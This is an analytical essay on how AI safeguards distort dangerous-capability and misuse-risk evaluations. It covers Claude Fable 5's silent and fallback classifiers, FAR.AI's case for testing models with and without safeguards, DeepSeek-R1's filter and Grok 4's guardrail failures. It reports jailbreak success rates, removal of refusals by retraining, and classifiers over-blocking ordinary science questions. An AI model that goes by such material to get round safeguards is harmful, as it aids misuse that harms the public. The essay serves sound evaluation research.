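Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing on the same cases. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this for automated checks on the actions of AI agents. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have stopped. Both judges missed 5.2% of those actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. A judge paired with simple pattern-matching rules came close to independence. Nobody in the study was trying to beat the checks, so these figures are weak evidence of how the checks would perform against a determined attacker.

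The risk estimate also depends on how the safeguards are connected. ChatGPT agent's slower classifier checked only what the faster one sent to it, so dangerous content could get through if either missed it. If two classifiers connected this way each missed a different 1% of dangerous content, about 2% would get through, more than with either one alone. "Two layers of classifiers" could describe this arrangement or one in which each classifier backs up the other.

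### Which way the error runs

The direction of the error depends on what the developer left out, what the evaluator tested, and which risk the evaluator is trying to judge. The percentages below come from the illustrative examples above.

| What the evaluator tested | What the developer left out | Risk to judge | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded system, direct requests | That safeguards were on | Inherent | Too low: 20% instead of 80% |
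| Guarded system, direct requests | How often attackers get past a block | Residual | Too low: 0.8% instead of 4.8% |
| Guarded system | That some products or users lack the safeguards | Residual | Too low for those products or users |
| Unguarded model | The product's safeguards | Inherent | None |
| Unguarded model | The product's safeguards | Residual | Too high: 80% instead of 4.8% |
| Model with refusal training but no classifiers | The refusal training | Inherent | Too low |
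| Model with refusal training but no classifiers | The product's classifiers | Residual | Too high |
| Two backup classifiers, each tested alone | That they miss the same requests | Residual | Too low: 0.008% instead of 0.8% |

Developers often run tests in the setup shown in the rows on refusal training. If refusal training alone blocks 75% of the tasks, the evaluator again sees a score of 20%. That is far below the model's ability of 80%, but about four times the 4.8% that an attacker could get from the finished product. The score could therefore wrongly reassure some readers and wrongly alarm others.

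### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every hazardous task the same weight and counts every block as complete, although some tasks are more harmful than others and some blocks are only partial. Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 frontier models they compared sometimes hedged and then helped anyway on the riskiest prompts, which a yes-or-no block rate can't capture. The formula also leaves out how many people want to do harm, how long they will keep trying, and whether they could manage without AI.

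Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, sketch a fuller model that includes these. It estimates the expected damage in a year as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts to cause harm, D is the damage if one succeeds, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) is the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend. (This f is not the share of blocked tasks.) The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. To find how much damage the AI adds, the developer subtracts the damage it would expect if it had never released the model.

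In this risk model, safeguards reduce risk by taking up attackers' time. If someone needs ten days with the unguarded AI but loses another thirty to blocks and bans, forty days of work gives them only the chance of success that ten days would have given without safeguards. A safeguard that determined people can always beat may therefore still prevent most of the harm, if few attackers are that patient. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false, although a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that the AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.

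The extra detail makes the model more realistic, but an outside evaluator still can't separate c from b in a single score and now has several more quantities to determine.

### FAR.AI's case for testing twice

The natural way to find the two unknowns is to test the model both without and with its safeguards. If it completes 80% of the tasks without them and 20% with them, then b = 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 0.75. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation FAR.AI, argue that developers should report both kinds of test because either one alone can mislead.

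The argument rests on four combinations of ability and refusal. A model that lacks dangerous abilities and also refuses dangerous requests is probably safe to release in any form, even with its weights public. A model that lacks the abilities but refuses weakly may be safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before it builds something more capable. Someone who saw only the ability score wouldn't know that the safeguards needed work.

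Bowen and colleagues think a developer may be able to offer a model with dangerous abilities through a restricted API if the model refuses reliably. The developer should then keep the weights secret, guard them against theft, and be very careful about letting customers retrain the model. If such a model refuses weakly, it needs stronger safeguards before any release. A test of refusals alone can't distinguish a capable model from a harmless one if both refuse, though only the harmless one is a sensible candidate for public weights.

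Bowen and colleagues then looked at what developers were actually reporting, and found that they rarely reported both:

- OpenAI came out best. Its card for o1 compared versions with and without safeguards and described the methods.
- Anthropic used what it called a "low-refusal" version for its weapons-related tests, without saying how low. It reported whether the model had crossed certain thresholds and gave no results for the guarded product.
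- Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only guarded versions. It said that the model refused more often than its predecessors but didn't give a rate.
- Meta said that it had detected no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1, without making clear whether it had tested the model with safeguards or without. In its cybersecurity tests, models that it described as running "without guardrails" still refused some requests.
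- DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of dangerous-capability tests of either kind.

In terms of the formula, Google reported something close to s, Anthropic something close to c, and OpenAI both. A policymaker comparing Google's results with Anthropic's would have been comparing different quantities. Outside evaluators couldn't fill the gap, because METR and the UK institute mostly tested guarded models through an API. The survey is nearly two years old and some practices have changed since, but the same confusion can arise whenever a developer doesn't label its tests.

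### Four models and 39 questions

Bowen and colleagues also tried to measure ability and refusal separately for four then-leading models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to unguarded versions, so they used WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that test weapons-related knowledge but look harmless enough that models almost never refuse them. Because b is close to zero on these questions, the score should be close to c.

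To measure refusal, they had GPT-4o turn the questions into open-ended requests closer to what a malicious user might ask. They ran those through Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and kept the 39 it flagged as unsafe. A separate AI grader then labeled whether each model had complied.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
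| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

All four models are now outdated, but the results still illustrate the identification problem well. Multiplying the two columns gives roughly what a test of the guarded system would find if the formula held. The result is 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 7% to 11% for o1, so GPT-4o would look several times more capable even though the two did about equally well on the chemistry. Gemini's result is roughly 5% to 7%, close to o1's, even though Gemini had much less chemistry knowledge.

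The right safeguards for each model depend on what level of accuracy is dangerous. If 60% is too high, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before release, o1 is a candidate for a restricted API, and Claude and Gemini might be safe even with public weights. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, all four are fit for release, and GPT-4o's weak refusals are a problem for its successors. Bowen and colleagues give both readings without claiming to know which threshold is right. They present the study as a demonstration, which is wise because it used only 39 questions. A compliance rate of 10% to 15% is four to six questions, far too few to rank o1, Claude and Gemini against each other, though GPT-4o clearly differs from them, having complied with about 20.

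### The trouble with a guarded stand-in

The multiple-choice method works around the lack of unguarded models, but it changes what the test measures. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that it gives only a lower bound on what an unguarded model could do. Even that bound may be too high if the ability in question is carrying out a dangerous task, because recognising the right answer in a list is easier than producing it, and a model that picks at random from four options scores 25% on average. Gemini's 45% could therefore overstate how much useful help it would have given with its safeguards off.

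The team checked the method on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, which they could retrain so that they seldom refused. On multiple-choice questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 54% before retraining and 52% after, and the two larger models' scores didn't change. A guarded model therefore seems to be a fair substitute for an unguarded one on questions that neither refuses.

The open-ended results did not fit the formula. Retraining cut the same 8-billion-parameter model's refusals from 80% of the dangerous questions to 8%, which should have more than quadrupled its share of correct answers. Instead, that share fell from 18% to 15%. Another model got 18% right while refusing 84%, which is impossible if a refusal can't be correct. Bowen and colleagues point to errors by the AI grader and say they trust the multiple-choice scores more. The impossible result suggests that they are right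 about the grader. But this was their only direct check of whether removing refusals produces more correct answers to dangerous questions, and it did not show that it does.

One objection to Bowen and colleagues' proposal is that a developer doesn't need both measurements to show that a release is safe. It can argue either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the safeguards stop people from using it, since the risk is a product of two factors and is small if either is small. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also guide preparation for later models and for the day a safeguard fails. The objection seems fair for a model that can't do the dangerous tasks. It is much weaker for one that relies on its safeguards, because a developer can change or switch off a filter long after the test, and only the unguarded score shows what the model could do without it.

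In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski and the same three colleagues measured how the gap between guarded and unguarded models grows with model size. They multiplied each model's accuracy on benign proxy questions by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests, which is equivalent to the c(1 − b) formula. Across Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%. The guarded models usually complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, so the product stayed below 0.05 for all but one of them. With the safeguards removed, compliance was as high as 95% and the product rose with size.

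The product is still a rough proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues say, and it may be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on benign ones. They found the pattern in only two model families, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. But anyone who tracked only the guarded scores would have missed substantial growth in the models' knowledge of the subject, because those scores stayed roughly flat.

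## When a safeguard is mistaken for a lack of ability

Testers faced the identification problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The model's visible safeguards blocked so many test questions that testers had to decide whether they were scoring Fable 5 or the weaker model that answered in its place. Fable 5 also launched with a silent safeguard on AI research, so testers could not count how often it took effect.

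### The safeguard missing from the launch post

On 9 June Anthropic published a launch post listing three areas covered by Fable 5's new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (here, training a rival model on Claude's answers). Requests flagged in these areas would go to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

The 319-page system card described a fourth area in which Anthropic had limited Fable 5's help, "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced large language models. Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, reproduces the original passage in full.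 In that passage, Anthropic wrote that the user would not see this safeguard and that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Instead, Fable 5 itself would answer less effectively.

Anthropic named three ways of doing this. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user can't see. A steering vector is a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal calculations as it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so a company could load the altered weights only for flagged requests. Anthropic introduced the list with "such as", so readers couldn't tell which methods it was using. They also couldn't tell how much worse the answers would be. Anthropic did estimate that the affected 0.03% of traffic would be concentrated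 in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Some press reports got the mechanism wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, for example, describes researchers finding that the model would "quietly reroute requests to a lesser model". The card explicitly ruled out such a hidden fallback, which would also have been easier for an evaluator to detect. Opus 4.8 was on public sale, so anyone could have run the same tasks on it and compared the answers, but nobody outside Anthropic had a labelled copy of the weakened Fable 5 to compare with.

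### Two days of protest

The passage spread within hours. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, credited the writer Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it and said he believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported criticism from both open-source researchers, who often oppose Anthropic, and AI safety experts, who usually side with it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to be underhandedly denied access to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage".

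By early afternoon on 10 June, New York time, Goldman was reporting that Anthropic had backed down. A spokesperson apologised and told her, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the details Anthropic posted for developers. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice every time, and software using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic said it had chosen an invisible safeguard because it could launch one sooner and target it more narrowly.

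Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* marks the old passage as reversed within 48 hours. The revised card discusses the earlier version only in its change log and in a section on the model's welfare.

The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives because of the change while Anthropic refined the new classifiers. One reader who commented on the essay had already been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader added that Opus 4.8's work was good enough that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

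The silent version was in use so briefly that it probably distorted few published scores. It matters mostly as a precedent, because it showed that a leading developer was willing to weaken a model on one subject without telling users.

### Kapoor's argument about early warning

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how people evaluate AI, argued that such a safeguard affects outside testing because evaluators can't tell whether a model was unable to do a task or was blocked from doing it.

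Evaluators can use Manski's bound when they can see which tasks a safeguard blocked. In a hypothetical test, a model completes 40 of 100 AI research tasks. If a visible safeguard blocked 15 of the others, the model's unguarded ability lies between 40% and 55%. If a silent safeguard interfered with only 5, the true range is 40% to 45%, but an evaluator who doesn't know that number can't rule out anything from 40% to 100%. So Anthropic's switch to a visible safeguard helped evaluators even if the new one fires more often.

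Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% is the share of requests affected across all its customers, most of whom never try to build a language model. It can't be used to work out the share affected in a benchmark of AI research tasks, where the safeguard might affect hardly any tasks or nearly all of them, depending on how closely they resemble frontier work.

Kapoor then argues that scores on AI research tasks lose their value as early warning. People outside the companies follow these scores because a model that does AI research well could speed up the development of its successors. If a developer weakens the public model on these tasks, the public scores can stay flat while the underlying ability rises, as happened with the guarded Llama 3 models. A developer also has little reason to add the safeguard until the ability is worth restricting, so the scores become misleading when outsiders most need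 them. Anthropic said it was acting "in light of the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development".

Anthropic restricted what customers could do with Fable 5, but its own staff could still use the unrestricted model to build the next one. Outsiders would therefore underestimate how well the model could do AI research inside a developer like Anthropic, where that skill matters most. Jeremy Howard, of the non-profit research group Fast AI, made a related complaint about power. He argued that a company worried about runaway progress should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, and that Anthropic had done the reverse.

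The card shows why an independent check would have been useful. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. It also saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. An outsider checking this on the public model would have tested a version that Anthropic had weakened on the relevant tasks, so the conclusions would have looked better supported than they were. This doesn't suggest that the conclusions were wrong, and Anthropic reports that METR's separate tests of the model were consistent with them. But early warning then depends on the developer and the testers it invites, because anyone with an ordinary account can test only the weakened model.

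One objection is that closed AI systems have always had hidden layers. Evaluators who test a model through an API have never known everything that happens between their question and the answer, yet they have published useful scores. On this view, users need to know only a product's practical accuracy, meaning how often it does what people ask of it. An engineer choosing between two products does not need the score of a version she cannot buy.

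This is a good answer for the engineer, but it doesn't address Kapoor's point. Early warning depends on what the developer's own staff can do with the model, which the practical accuracy of a weakened public version doesn't measure. Hidden safeguards have always added some error to scores, but one that lowers quality on a single subject, and only when the request looks advanced, removes most of the information in the scores about that subject.

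Even customers find it harder to judge how accurate a safeguard is in practice when it is silent. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the safety researchers its author had spoken to could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Users also can't report false positives they don't know about, and the essay says such complaints helped make Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. It warns that a silent safeguard could grow in scope while users noticed only that the model seemed to have got worse.

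### Three ways to score a blocked question

The visible safeguards affected far more tests than the silent one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how independent evaluators handled them. Each evaluator had to decide what to do about questions that Fable 5's classifiers stopped, which Opus 4.8 answered instead if the evaluator had turned on fallback.

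They could count every correct answer, whichever model gave it. They could give credit only for Fable 5's own answers and treat each refusal as a failure. Or they could leave out the affected tasks and score Fable 5 on the rest. If x is the share of all tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, y the share that Opus 4.8 completed after a block, and f the share that the classifiers blocked, the three scores are:

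- with fallback: x + y
- with refusals as failures: x
- on untouched tasks only: x / (1 − f)

The first measures the product for a customer who has fallback turned on. The second measures it for a customer who doesn't, and who gets no answer when a classifier fires. The third comes closest to the model's own ability, but only for the kinds of task the classifiers don't block. None of them gives the unguarded ability c on the whole test. Measuring that would require running Mythos 5 on the blocked tasks, and Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public.

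| Test | With fallback | Refusals as failures | Untouched tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | 64.9 | – | – |
| Artificial Analysis, Humanity's Last Exam | 53% | – | – |
| Vals AI, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | – |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | – | 22.8% |

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, tested Fable 5 before its release using the first rule. Fable 5 ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, and Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the tasks and scored 53%, more than seven points above Opus 4.8 alone.

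From those two numbers, we can calculate a range for Fable 5's own score on Humanity's Last Exam. If Opus 4.8 got all the blocked questions right and Fable 5 would have got them all wrong, Fable 5's score without the safeguard would be 44%. If Opus 4.8 got them all wrong and Fable 5 would have got them all right, Fable 5's score would be 62%. Both extremes are unlikely. The range is twice as wide as Manski's bound because a blended score also doesn't show which model answered correctly. Artificial Analysis could have halved the range by publishing Fable 5's own correct answers separately, but it did publish the fallback rate beside the score, and nobody could calculate a range without that rate.

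Results from Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, show how much a model's score can depend on how refusals are counted. Fable 5 refused so many questions through the API, especially on biology and cybersecurity, that Vals AI ran it with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. The Batch reports a second set of Vals AI scores that count those refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, counting them as failures lowered Fable 5's accuracy from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

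The 55.56% score is a poor measure of how much science Fable 5 knows. Opus 4.8 supplied the 37.6-point difference between the two scores, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. That leaves at most 6.8% that Fable 5 could have answered wrongly, so it was right on at least 89% of the questions it answered. Someone who saw only the lower score would mistake a strong science model for a mediocre one. The higher score is also a flawed measure of Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 gave about two-fifths of the correct answers.

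Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average over many kinds of work can hide a safeguard that has made one kind impossible to measure, so evaluators need to report the safeguard's effect on each benchmark.

### Long tasks and missing scores

Benchmarks made of long tasks are harder to score because the classifiers can trigger partway through a task. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) introduces a test of more than 1,000 professional tasks in 55 fields, developed with over 250 industry experts. According to The Batch, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, often because the classifiers misclassified science questions as cybersecurity or biology risks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through.

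The evaluators separated out the tasks that Fable 5 had done alone. It passed 22.8% of those, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 23.8% and well ahead of Opus 4.8 at 15.8%. On the tasks where the safeguards had brought in Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The combined pass rate for both groups was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

It is tempting to read the drop from 22.8% to 17.6% as the cost of the safeguards, but the two groups contain different tasks, and those involving science may simply be harder. The figures also don't fit together as a plain average. If 35% of the tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the rest 22.8%, the composite would be about 21.0%, so the evaluators must have counted or weighted the groups in some other way. What the split does show is that Fable 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 where the safeguards left it alone. (These scores are now well out of date. The leader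 on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a later version with 122 public tasks, passes 45.9%.)

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Anthropic was keeping all traffic on the model for 30 days, partly to help it detect attacks spread over many requests. ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to agree to retain nothing, so that its test questions stay private. Anthropic had promised not to train on the stored data, but the questions would still have been outside ARC Prize's control. ARC Prize said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over its questions.

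In this case, a safeguard left the public with no score. That is better than a misleading score, provided people know the reason. Otherwise, they could take a blank on a leaderboard to mean that the developer had something to hide or that the model had done badly.

Anthropic also gives no result for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, which asks a model to reconstruct a program from its compiled form, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the system card. The task resembles a hacker taking software apart, and it triggers the cyber classifiers. The Batch's chart shows a 100% fallback rate on that test, so Opus 4.8 would have produced any score reported for Fable 5.

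Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, but Anthropic's cybersecurity tests produced three different results for them. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 with fallback scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was answering the requests. When requests were blocked with no fallback, Fable 5 made no progress. Anthropic labelled all three results, so a careful reader can tell what each one means. Anyone who copied the last result into a table without its label would be wrongly reporting that one of the world's best hacking models lacks hacking ability.

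### From a notice to a log entry

Anthropic's apps displayed a notice for every fallback, so the company could truthfully say that users would see each one. But evaluators seldom use the apps. They use a harness, a program that sends a model hundreds of tasks and collects the answers, where a notice meant for a person may appear only as a log entry.

This happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which some evaluators used as their harness. It switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 automatically and recorded the switch as a separate event in its log, not in the text of the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. An evaluator who didn't know to look would have missed the safeguard and credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work, even though Anthropic had described the safeguard publicly and Claude Code had recorded each use of it.

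The API can cause the opposite mistake, because a harness that ignores the reason code for a refusal records only an empty reply. MemClaw's *PeerRank · Run "Mondial"* (2026) describes a small test in which four of Fable 5's 80 answers came back blank. The API had logged them as successful requests, so three judges scored each blank as an answer and gave it about one out of ten. As a result, Fable 5 came last for factual knowledge. Without the twelve scores for blanks, its overall average would have been about 8.8, which would have put it in first place.

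MemClaw, a vendor running its own contest, inferred from the empty replies that the model had refused. This is plausible because the model had scored 9.90 on logic. Even if the blanks had some other cause, four missing answers, 5% of the total, can move a model from the top of a ranking when the harness records them as bad answers.

Some blocks come so late that even with a good log, it's unclear whose work to score. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1, the September successor, on biological data analysis and found that on most of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun the analysis. Before these refusals, the model had written a median of about 1,900 tokens, or chunks of text, and run a median of four commands. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a type of file biologists use for data on individual cells. An evaluator can't predict such blocks by reading the questions beforehand,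 because the trigger may be in the data or in the model's own work. If a fallback model finishes the job, it may also be following a good plan made by the stronger model, in which case both models contributed to the result.

### Fallback rates that don't compare

The testers' fallback rates ranged widely around Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a benchmark of office and professional work, compared with 9% on Humanity's Last Exam. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are consistent with Anthropic's, because ordinary sessions contain far less virology than a science exam does. An evaluator therefore can't use the developer's average to correct a benchmark score.

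The units also vary. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens across its index, but its June figure was 8% of tasks. Fable 5.1's classifiers may well have fired less often, but we can't tell by comparing these figures, because a blocked task might need a very short or very long answer.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is a better example of reporting. It names both fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and says they helped with 23 of the 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with their help and 79.03% when those tasks counted as failures. The difference is 16 tasks, so 16 of the 23 succeeded with the fallback models' help. A reader can use the count of affected tasks and both scores to work out how much of the model's ability the safeguards could be hiding.

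Small gaps between models' scores deserve particular suspicion. In July, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Claude Opus 5 had beaten Fable 5 by 61 points to 60 on a revised version of the Artificial Analysis index. Opus 5 answers biology and chemistry questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those subjects, while Fable 5's score included answers from a fallback model. The one-point lead could come from this difference in safeguards, so it can't establish which model is more capable.

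The closest thing to an experiment came after US export controls had interrupted access to Fable 5 in June. Anthropic re-released the model with added safeguards, and Mercor, which builds benchmarks of professional work, reran its tests. Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, fell by about ten points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from the half of the test in which the model has to find faults using the kind of monitoring data a running system produces, where its score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. It lost two points on the other half, which involves connecting pieces of software. On a separate test of office work as an agent, its score went from 43.6% to 43.3%.

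Mercor attributes the loss to the new safeguards. That is the most likely explanation, because a model that had become less capable overall should have done worse on the other tests too, and because searching a system's records for its weak point looks a lot like hacking. Yet Mercor summed up the pattern by saying that the re-release "seems to struggle with diagnosis", which suggests that the model had lost a skill. Counting the debugging tasks on which a classifier fired would show how much of the drop came from blocking rather than lost ability.

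## When working safeguards are left out of the count

The opposite mistake is to blame a product for harm that its safeguards already prevent. Outsiders judged DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and Claude Fable 5 more harshly than the developers did. Overlooked or misunderstood safeguards explain only part of the difference for DeepSeek-R1 and little of it for Grok 4. The dispute over Fable 5 was about how to interpret a safeguard that Anthropic had already described.

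### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone could download the weights or use the model through DeepSeek's own online service. In September, *Nature* published the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Its supplement describes a safeguard on the official service, which DeepSeek calls a risk control system.

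After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven rules. V3 lists any rules the answer breaks, and the service uses that list to decide whether to withdraw the answer. DeepSeek published the rules in full but not the keywords.

To measure the effect, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics, translated them into English, and had GPT-4o label every answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks attached to the questions.

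| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Refused, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Refused, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

The filter removed about two-thirds of the unsafe answers to plain questions. It also removed some safe ones, since the share of safe answers fell from 69.2% to 64.2%. If R1 wrote much the same answers in both runs, nearly a quarter of the answers the filter removed were safe.

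An evaluator who tested R1 alone and presented the result as a finding about DeepSeek's service would have overstated the rate of unsafe answers threefold on plain questions and twentyfold under jailbreaks. Nobody could have corrected this overestimate of residual risk without figures for both R1 alone and the service.

The numbers have limits, though. DeepSeek ran the test itself. The topics include gambling, superstition and the ethics of marriage, so an "unsafe" answer may be far from catastrophic. The filter may also be less effective against jailbreaks than the 4.3% figure suggests, because DeepSeek attached ready-made templates to questions it had already written, which left any keywords in those questions for the filter to find. Determined attackers who write their own prompts might succeed more often.

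### Who gets the filtered version

The 8.5% figure applies only to DeepSeek's own service. The keyword list, the rules and the call to V3 all run on the company's servers and don't come with the weights. Someone who runs R1 on their own computer, or uses a hosting company that hasn't built a filter, gets the model that gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, or 85.9% under jailbreaks. DeepSeek-AI makes the same point and advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to add a similar system.

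For users who download the weights, a test of the bare model doesn't overestimate the risk and may underestimate it, because they can retrain the model. In *Illusory Safety* (February 2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested a smaller downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1, which refused almost every harmful request until they removed its refusals with further training. They concluded that evaluators should treat any model that people can retrain as the most dangerous version of itself. That conclusion concerns inherent risk, which a filter on DeepSeek's servers doesn't change.

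Murphy and colleagues also tried jailbreaks on the full-size R1 and found it somewhat less resistant than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They don't specify whether they ran the weights themselves or used a hosted copy. If they ran the weights, the result describes the model people download. If they used DeepSeek's own service, the filter may already have been working, in which case the result would need no correction for it.

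R1 did well on some outside safety tests in early 2025. DeepSeek's supplement includes scores that HELM, Stanford University's independent testing platform, listed that April. R1 scored between 95% and 98% on four safety benchmarks, close to its American rivals. The large gap was on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that DeepSeek ran itself. R1 scored 35.0% there without the filter and 89.3% with it. DeepSeek attributes much of the low score to R1 writing out copyrighted song lyrics when asked.

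The lower of R1's two figures is the right one for a regulator to use for consumer protection, because a teenager typing into DeepSeek's app gets the filtered version. Someone planning a crime can download the model instead, and has good reason to. The filter on the official service therefore reduces the risk of deliberate misuse of R1 much less than the drop from 85.9% to 4.3% suggests.

The missing information matters more when people compare companies. DeepSeek reports that its figures for other developers' models include any external safeguards those developers were running. Comparing R1 alone with GPT-4o therefore compares a model without external safeguards to one that may have them. The two score similarly on plain questions, at 25.2% for R1 and 22.0% for GPT-4o. Under jailbreaks, R1 looks almost three times worse, and readers can't tell how much of that gap comes from OpenAI's model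 and how much from the filters around it.

DeepSeek documented its own filter but also had to guess about other developers' filters. When o1 refused half of the plain questions, DeepSeek wrote that OpenAI was "presumably" using strict controls outside the model.

### Grok 4's first six weeks

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. On the next two days a tester who was new to the forum LessWrong tried the model on requests that almost any developer would want it to refuse. The resulting post, *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), reports that it complied with requests in several dangerous categories, and that this took no sophisticated jailbreak.

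The tester updated the post on 15 July to report that simple keyword filters had begun to block some chemical, biological and self-harm queries, but did not stop any of the methods described there. By the next day, the tester had spoken to a member of xAI's safety staff and could see no further changes.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, describes a very different product. xAI had put a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks into the system prompt, and used automated filters to reject several classes of harmful request. On thousands of harmful queries in six languages, Grok 4 now answered 0% of the plain ones and at most 1% of those with a jailbreak. It did less well as an agent, where it carried out 14% of malicious tasks even without a jailbreak.

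The card describes the system in August, while the tester was judging the one that customers were using in July, so someone who reads only the card could conclude that the tester had exaggerated. In the card, xAI credits the refusal policy in the system prompt with making Grok 4 refuse "far more harmful requests", which suggests that the difference between the two systems was large.

xAI's table has no row for Grok 4 without the new system prompt, so readers can't work out what the July version would have scored or how much the prompt helped. The best evidence about that version is still a stranger's forum post. DeepSeek published figures with and without its safeguards, so readers can calculate the difference.

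The test is decent evidence for the claim. The tester used the live product, so any safeguard that acts before an answer is delivered could take effect, whether or not xAI had documented it. The test would have missed only safeguards that act later, such as monitoring that ends in a ban. Even a perfect model card on launch day would not have changed the answers the tester got.

The tester wrote in a later comment that classifiers were supposed to catch this behaviour but worked poorly. If so, xAI could have truthfully listed those classifiers in a July card and still misled readers into assuming more protection than existed.

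The post goes too far when it infers from the missing card and the bad answers that xAI had probably done little meaningful testing before release. A conversation with the model can't establish what happened inside the company. A card describing the tests xAI had run could have helped here. The tester also tried only a handful of requests and skipped advanced biological weapons and malicious code, so the post shows that the safeguards failed easily but doesn't measure how often.

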